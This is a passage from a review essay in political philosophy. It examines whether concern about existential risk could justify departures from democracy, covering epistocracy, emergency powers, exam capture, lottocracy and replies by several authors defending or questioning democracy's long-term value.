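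They conflict over epistocracy. Giving more power to knowledgeable citizens makes decision-making power unequal and would probably make the effective electorate less diverse. It would also give those citizens more influence over society's aims. A voter who understands virology may be better at judging whether a laboratory is safe, but that knowledge doesn't settle how much freedom or prosperity people should give up for extra safety.

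They also disagree about the public. Cremer and Kemp deny that cognitive biases make people unconcerned about global catastrophes. They cite surveys that show little support for using nuclear weapons, and citizens' assemblies that have recommended far-reaching climate policies. Porter and Gibbons rely on evidence about ordinary voters. The two sets of findings are compatible, because the same person could choose well after several weekends of expert briefings and badly in a polling booth. We can learn little from either about how citizens would judge the dangers of engineered viruses.

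### From high stakes to emergency powers

Many philosophers besides Porter and Gibbons think that outcomes can justify limits on democracy. In *High Stakes Instrumentalism*, Halstead (2016) argues that almost all democratic theorists accept such limits when the stakes are high enough. High stakes instrumentalism is the principle that if one set of procedures would produce severe injustice and another feasible set would not, we ought to use the second. Even philosophers who value political equality for its own sake tend to accept this principle, because few think that a majority may violate fundamental rights. Halstead counts Rawls among them, since Rawls denied that majorities could take away the social minimum that meets people's basic needs.

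The principle gives limited support to the case for political experimentation. It applies when a procedure *would* avoid the injustice, whereas Porter and Gibbons say only that some untried system might. It also doesn't require an undemocratic procedure, since a reformed democracy that avoided the same injustice would satisfy it. Halstead argues that every existing democracy routinely produces severe injustice, but he doesn't defend the principle and is unsure whether undemocratic procedures would do better.

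In *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, Mittiga (2021) applies similar reasoning to emergency powers. A government has what Mittiga calls foundational legitimacy if it can keep its citizens safe, now and in the future. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses power in ways they can accept, which today usually means respecting democracy and individual rights. Normally a government can do both. When it can't, safety comes first, as it did when governments restricted movement and association during the COVID-19 pandemic.

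Mittiga thinks climate change is, or may soon become, grave enough to force the same choice. Democratic publics have defeated even modest carbon taxes, and if democratic limits block urgent action, legitimacy may permit or even require authoritarian measures. He offers this as a warning and as a reason to act before the emergency arrives. Whether authoritarian governments would protect the climate better is a separate question. *Confronting Our Common Enemy* (2025), an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, questions whether regime type is the main constraint, since pro-carbon interests can capture policy in democracies and autocracies alike.

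Wars and epidemics end, but some danger of extinction will always remain, so if the emergency argument covered existential risk, a government could keep its special powers forever. Barrett and Schmidt, who on balance think longtermism strengthens the practical case for democracy, reply that a perpetual state of emergency should alarm longtermists in particular. Such a government could lock in bad values or fall under lasting totalitarian control. They add that few theorists believe a state can become legitimate just by doing enough good.

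### Do the liberal safeguards hold?

Porter and Gibbons argue about what justice permits in reasonably favourable circumstances, not in an emergency. Rawls allowed societies to suspend some liberties in unfavourable circumstances, but he thought that circumstances in the United States were reasonably favourable even under the threat of nuclear war, and Porter and Gibbons accept this. They set two safeguards, that only liberal systems qualify and that any political inequality must benefit everyone. They also deny that unequal political power must insult anyone's moral status. Judges, for example, can overrule other citizens on constitutional questions without implying that those citizens are morally inferior.

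None of this supports a ruler who cancels elections and jails critics. The safeguards are weaker than they look, though, because Porter and Gibbons concede that other requirements of justice might also have to be given up. They add that grave dangers short of extinction, such as war and climate change, might prompt revisions too.

Freedom of speech allows biologists to publish methods that a terrorist could use to engineer a pandemic, and privacy makes a secret laboratory harder to find. Arguing for restrictions on either is at least as easy as arguing against equal votes. A state could repeat the same argument to move from unequal votes to censorship and then to mass surveillance, which suggests that the argument proves too much.

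Porter and Gibbons's definition of existential catastrophe gives them a partial answer. Permanently abolishing freedom of conscience would come close to destroying people's ability to form and pursue a conception of the good, so the parties could hardly accept it as protection against that outcome. But this excludes only the worst cases and does little to protect liberties from partial or temporary restriction.

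### Who would write the exam?

The requirement that inequalities benefit everyone also depends on officials applying it honestly. Gibbons discusses this problem in *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture* (2025). Most epistocratic proposals use an exam to decide who gets more power, and whoever writes it can choose questions that their supporters are likely to answer correctly, which Gibbons calls selection capture. Epistocracy might otherwise reduce the influence of interest groups, since better-informed voters could watch legislators more closely, but a rigged exam would undermine that advantage.

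Gibbons first claims that critics have overstated the problem. Even if one party controls the exam, its opponents can go to court, as Americans have sometimes done successfully against racial gerrymandering. They can also teach their supporters the answers. Gibbons concedes that both defences have serious limits. Courts may side with the government, or refuse to rule, as the US Supreme Court has done on partisan gerrymandering. It is also easier to select people who already know the answers than to teach people who don't.

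The second claim is that capture threatens many institutions besides epistocracy. A government can use laws against misinformation to silence its critics, admit immigrants who are likely to support it, or set taxes that drive its opponents' voters away. Anyone who rejects epistocracy because it could be captured should be suspicious of these powers too. Gibbons finds it unclear whether epistocracy is more vulnerable than these powers are, but still considers capture a serious problem for it.

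This does little to protect political experimentalism, since the same fault in other institutions doesn't make a trial any safer. The defences in the first claim also depend on independent courts and an organised opposition, both of which a party that had captured the system would want to weaken. Gibbons compares institutions by the rights at stake and the likelihood of capture, but not by how easily citizens could reverse a capture. Voters can remove a government that abuses its power to tax, but people who lost their votes to a rigged exam can't vote out the government that rigged it. A lottocracy needs no exam, so it is safer in this respect, although officials could still try to control which experts its members hear.

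### How much danger of tyranny would cancel the gain?

Capture would do the most damage if it were permanent. Porter and Gibbons' definition of existential catastrophe includes irreversible oppression, so a failed experiment could in principle cause the kind of disaster it aimed to prevent. A failed trial in one country would fall far short of this, since the resulting regime would have to spread across the world and last. Barrett and Schmidt cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that AI-driven surveillance and life extension might one day let dictators hold power for a very long time.

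The following illustration uses invented numbers, apart from Ord's 1 in 6 for the coming century. Suppose that political experiments have a 20% chance of finding a system that would cut this risk by a tenth, and that the world would then adopt it. The expected reduction is

1/6 × 1/10 × 1/5 = 1/300,

or about 0.33 percentage points. If the experiments and the reforms that followed them added more than about 1 in 300 to total risk by making permanent tyranny more likely, they would do more harm than good. The margin shrinks if the other numbers are less generous. Without Ord's contested estimate for AI, total risk is about 1 in 15 and the threshold falls to 1 in 750. If the chance of finding a better system is 5% and total risk is 1 in 6, the threshold is 1 in 1,200.

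Nobody can estimate the chance of permanent tyranny precisely enough for the calculation to settle whether a society should experiment. But by that calculation, a chance well under 1% could be enough to cancel the benefit, so small, reversible trials are much easier to defend. A town that chose its council by lottery for four years would add almost nothing to the risk of global tyranny and might still learn something. However, most of the benefit would come only when powerful states adopted the new system, which is also when capture would be most dangerous.

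Cremer and Kemp's demand for public approval suggests one way to limit that danger. Citizens with equal votes could authorise each trial in advance, and the trial could end automatically unless they voted to renew it. This would preserve a way back to democracy, but leave the final decision with the voters whose judgement Porter and Gibbons distrust.

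## How has the paper been received, and where has the debate gone since?

Scholars have paid the paper little attention so far. In March 2026, about twenty months after Porter and Gibbons published it online, Lingnan University's record showed two citations in Scopus, a database of academic publications. The count doesn't show whether those works discuss the argument or only mention it, and there seems to be no published reply.

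The argument got more discussion before publication. Porter and Gibbons presented it at the Rust Belt PPE Workshop and at two events on Rawls, and they thank twelve named colleagues for comments. One is Alexandra Oprea, whose views on electoral democracy Gibbons criticised in 2025.

The only identifiable citation is in a footnote by Barrett and Schmidt, which Scopus may not count because it refers to a 2022 version of the paper. Barrett and Schmidt call for more research on what longtermism implies for particular theories of justice, and they mention the paper as an example of how concern about catastrophe might lead Rawls's parties to choose different principles. They neither endorse nor criticise the argument.

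Other writers have since taken up the question of whether democracy can protect the distant future, but without discussing Porter and Gibbons.

### Does concern for the far future favour democracy?

Barrett and Schmidt accept that elections focus politicians on the next few years and make them answerable only to living people. They still conclude that longtermism "seems more likely to reinforce rather than challenge" the case for democracy as a means to good results.

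Some of their reasons concern benefits that build up. Democracies tend to have better human rights records, health and education, and because political institutions tend to last, even a modest yearly advantage could add up over centuries. Democracies also go to war less, especially with each other. Other reasons concern a society's ability to change. Some theorists argue that democracies are better at experimenting and learning from feedback, and others that they better resist capture by elites. Barrett and Schmidt add that democracy may lower the risk that tyranny or a society's mistaken values become permanent.

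Much of this evidence isn't about existential risk, and Porter and Gibbons could accept most of it, since they claim only that democracy may not *always* minimise that risk. Barrett and Schmidt's reasons instead count against dropping democracy as a requirement because of doubts about it.

They also complicate the case for experiments. Barrett and Schmidt themselves favour institutional experimentation because it could make institutions better at improving. But if democracies learn from experiments better than other systems do, a society that tried giving up democracy would lose some of its ability to learn from the result.

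Barrett and Schmidt then ask whether long-run questions are too hard for ordinary voters. Besides Condorcet's theorem, they discuss the Diversity Trumps Ability result, which says that under certain conditions a diverse group outperforms a group of experts. When one member gets stuck on a problem, another who thinks differently may improve on the best solution so far. Both results require the members to be competent enough. If voters aren't competent enough on long-run questions, that would seem to support epistocracy, but experts may be hardly better, because nobody is very good at such questions. In that case, Barrett and Schmidt suggest, societies may have to rely on diverse crowds.

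This helps democracy only if voters do better than chance. Suppose eleven experts each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, 10,001 voters each have a 51% chance, and everyone judges independently. A majority of the experts will be right about 75% of the time, and a majority of the voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter's chance is 49%, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time. Porter and Gibbons doubt that typical voters do better than chance on existential risk, so on their view the experts' weakness is no reason to trust the electorate instead.

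If hardly anyone knows how to reduce existential risk, an exam can't select people who do, which weakens the case for epistocracy. This is less of a problem for lottocracy, because an assembly chosen by lottery can be roughly as diverse as the population.

### Would protecting the future mean replacing democracy?

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, apparently from 2025, Gregory and Maheshwari argue that Barrett and Schmidt can't have both institutional longtermism and democracy. They think that institutions able to protect the far future would need five features:

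- permanence, because work such as pandemic preparedness takes decades and a later government could otherwise abolish the body responsible
- irreversibility, because a body can survive while politicians overturn its decisions or cut its budget to nothing
- authority based on expertise, because most voters and politicians can't judge complex risks far into the future
- insulation from popular pressure, through guaranteed funding and terms of perhaps 20 years, because living voters pay the costs and may never see the benefits
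- priority for future people whenever their interests conflict with ours, because there could be so many more of them

Gregory and Maheshwari then describe four features that make a government democratic over time. In their "Substitution Test", they replace each feature with what they think longtermism requires and ask whether the result is still a democracy.

| Feature of democracy | What it means | What replaces it | Example |
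|---|---|---|---|
| Periodicity | Officials must regularly ask citizens to renew their power | Permanence | A council for future generations whose members may serve for life |
| Reversibility | Later majorities can undo earlier decisions | Irreversibility | AI safety rules that only a 90% majority can change |
| Contemporaneity | Officials answer to the people who live alongside them | Insulation, and priority for future people | A board that can overrule present majorities on behalf of later generations |
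| Openness | Citizens can keep changing their minds about the future they want | Authority based on expertise | A panel of specialists with binding power over technology policy |

Gregory and Maheshwari compare the four substitutions to replacing the parts of a car. A car with a new engine is still a car, but someone who also replaces the wheels, transmission, steering and frame has built something else. A country that made all four substitutions might still hold elections, but they deny that it would be a democracy. They allow that humanity's survival might justify the loss, but they object that longtermists promise to protect the far future without giving anything up.

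Democracies already have some long-lasting institutions that voters can't easily control, such as the US Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve. Gregory and Maheshwari reply that democratic choice eventually becomes impossible if enough institutions work this way. But that makes the problem one of degree, and a test that replaces everything at once can't show how much a democracy could safely replace.

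In the only posted reply to the essay, a commenter objects that longtermism doesn't require the five features, even if a longtermist might want them. A policy that a simple majority could repeal would still do some good. An animal welfare campaigner might wish that nobody could repeal animal welfare laws, but this doesn't make animal welfare incompatible with democracy. The commenter suggests that a longtermist government could devote, say, 10% of public resources to the long term and decide on the rest in the usual way. Longtermists also have their own reason to leave important decisions open, since later generations will probably know more about how to improve the future.

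The reply convincingly answers the word "requires", since John and MacAskill's futures assembly, for instance, has no power to entrench anything. But Gregory and Maheshwari could answer that a later government could abolish such a body, as happened to the commissioners in Israel and Hungary. The proposed 10% has the same problem. If voters can cut it, it may disappear in the next recession, and if they can't, some of the entrenchment returns.

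How much longtermist policies need to be entrenched therefore depends partly on how hostile voters would be to them. Barrett and Schmidt cite surveys by Eric Martinez and Christoph Winter in which most lay people and legal professionals thought the law should protect future people much more than it does. People may feel differently when they learn what that protection would cost, but the surveys suggest that longtermist policies wouldn't always need protection from the public.

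Gregory and Maheshwari assume that a democratic government is accountable to living people. Barrett and Schmidt discuss two principles that might widen the electorate, one including everyone a decision affects and the other everyone it binds. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman objects that we can't rule future people, because they can repeal our laws. That objection loses its force if we make the laws nearly impossible to repeal, so the more firmly a country entrenches a policy, the stronger the claim that future people are subject to it and deserve representation. But a representative they can't choose or dismiss would do little to restore the control that Gregory and Maheshwari want each generation to keep.

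Gregory and Maheshwari reject the idea that experts are hardly better than lay people. They say an AI safety researcher understands the technical dangers better than the average legislator. Gregory and Maheshwari may be right about some questions, and Barrett and Schmidt about others. A virologist knows far more than most voters about how a laboratory leak happens, but probably not much more about what society will need in a thousand years. Porter and Gibbons's argument depends mainly on the first kind of question, so it can hold even if we are quite sceptical about long-range forecasting.

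Gregory and Maheshwari also agree with Porter and Gibbons that accountability to living voters gets in the way of long-term policy. But they define democracy differently, which changes how political experimentalism looks. In a lottocracy, one of the systems experimentalism would let societies try, lawmakers could serve short terms, later assemblies could reverse their decisions, and the future would stay open. Citizens would have no regular vote to renew or remove their rulers, but the system could be closer to Gregory and Maheshwari's ideal than an elected government surrounded by permanent expert councils.

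### Can liberal democracy adapt instead?

In *Liberalism Forever* (Institute for Law and AI, August 2026), Goldstein and Salib argue for adapting ordinary liberal institutions rather than inventing radical new ones. They define liberalism as a market economy with a democratic government, and ask whether advanced AI, space settlement and enormous economic growth would undermine the standard arguments for markets and democracy.

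They compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real problems in early industrial capitalism but failed to foresee how liberal societies would respond, for example by building welfare states. One could make a similar complaint about Porter and Gibbons, who doubt that democratic reform will go far enough. But past adaptation is weaker evidence that societies will avoid extinction than that they will solve economic problems. A society can go through many economic crises and learn from each, whereas our survival of the nuclear age so far may be partly luck.

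Goldstein and Salib discuss five arguments for democracy. They think the argument from the wisdom of crowds may weaken, because technology should make individual predictions so accurate that combining them adds little. In their view, the other four mostly hold up or get stronger.

One of these is about public goods, which benefit everyone at once, and draws on selectorate theory. The theory assumes that leaders want to stay in power and will buy the support they need as cheaply as they can. If a leader has $1 billion to spend and needs only 1,000 supporters, each can receive $1 million. If the leader needs 10 million, each can receive only $100, so it is cheaper to win them over with clean water or a vaccine programme that each values at more than $100. Democratic leaders need many supporters, so they have a reason to provide public goods.

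The reasoning works best for benefits that supporters notice. Voters can't see a pandemic that never happened, and many of the people it would have killed live abroad or haven't been born. So the theory gives a reason to prefer democracy to autocracy, but it doesn't answer Porter and Gibbons's point about short-termism. Goldstein and Salib do discuss short time horizons when writing about markets. They suggest that people who lived for millennia would have selfish reasons to care about the distant future, but this does little to address short-termism among voters with ordinary lifespans.

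Another argument is that democracy can make promises credible. When the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may offer to share their wealth, but the poor know that the offer could lapse once the danger passes. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise hard to break. If this is right, an experiment that took votes away could make conflict more likely, a risk that Porter and Gibbons don't discuss.

The argument from error correction challenges Porter and Gibbons more directly. Goldstein and Salib argue that voters don't need to know which policy is best, as long as they can tell that things are going badly and vote the government out. If so, voter ignorance matters much less than Porter and Gibbons suppose.

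But error correction depends on surviving the error. Porter and Gibbons call the reduction of existential risk "a wholly proactive endeavor", since no one recovers from an existential catastrophe. Voters can punish a government for mishandling an ordinary epidemic, but not for human extinction. Error correction works much better against irreversible oppression, the other kind of existential catastrophe, because elections can remove a would-be tyrant early. Goldstein and Salib think this will matter even more if technology lets dictators live much longer. Rawls's parties would have to consider both dangers, and a system that improved preparation for pandemics could still be a bad choice if it made rulers harder to remove.

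The remaining argument is that democracy helps people with different values compromise. In *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures*, John (2025) makes a related case for giving everyone a say. If a single group controlled the future and had the wrong moral theory, it could destroy almost everything of value. Sharing power among many moral views hedges against that mistake. Voters don't have to be well informed for this to work, so the argument gives Rawls's parties a reason to keep equal votes even if Porter and Gibbons are right about ignorance. It also suits the original position, where nobody knows which values they will hold.

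Goldstein and Salib leave plenty of room for experiment within democracy. They imagine a future civilisation whose communities govern themselves in many different ways under a few shared rules. They describe democracy as a "meta-institution", meaning that it includes procedures for changing other institutions, such as voting systems. On that view, a democracy can run any trial that its voters can end, but a whole society that gave up democracy would lose the means of changing course. This is a reason to resist Porter and Gibbons's conclusion that justice should permit a society to give up democracy.

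They are more suspicious of grand plans for the future. They ask us to imagine a small, well-meaning group that could end democracy and seize power, with a 20% chance of achieving half of the best possible value. Keeping liberal democracy would certainly achieve 45%. The coup's expected value is only 10% (20% × 50%), so democracy is the much better choice, even though only the coup could achieve half. The example doesn't count directly against Porter and Gibbons, who exclude illiberal systems. It also assumes that democracy is certain to succeed, which they doubt.

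Goldstein and Salib defend democracy, but they too would allow some departures from the strict political equality that Porter and Gibbons want to stop requiring. If every AI system had a vote, whoever could afford to make the most copies could buy an election. They suggest denying the vote to AIs that merely serve particular people, or capping the share of the vote that AIs with goals of their own could cast. They also cite the US Senate, which gives small states the same number of seats as large ones, as a way to protect minorities from majorities.
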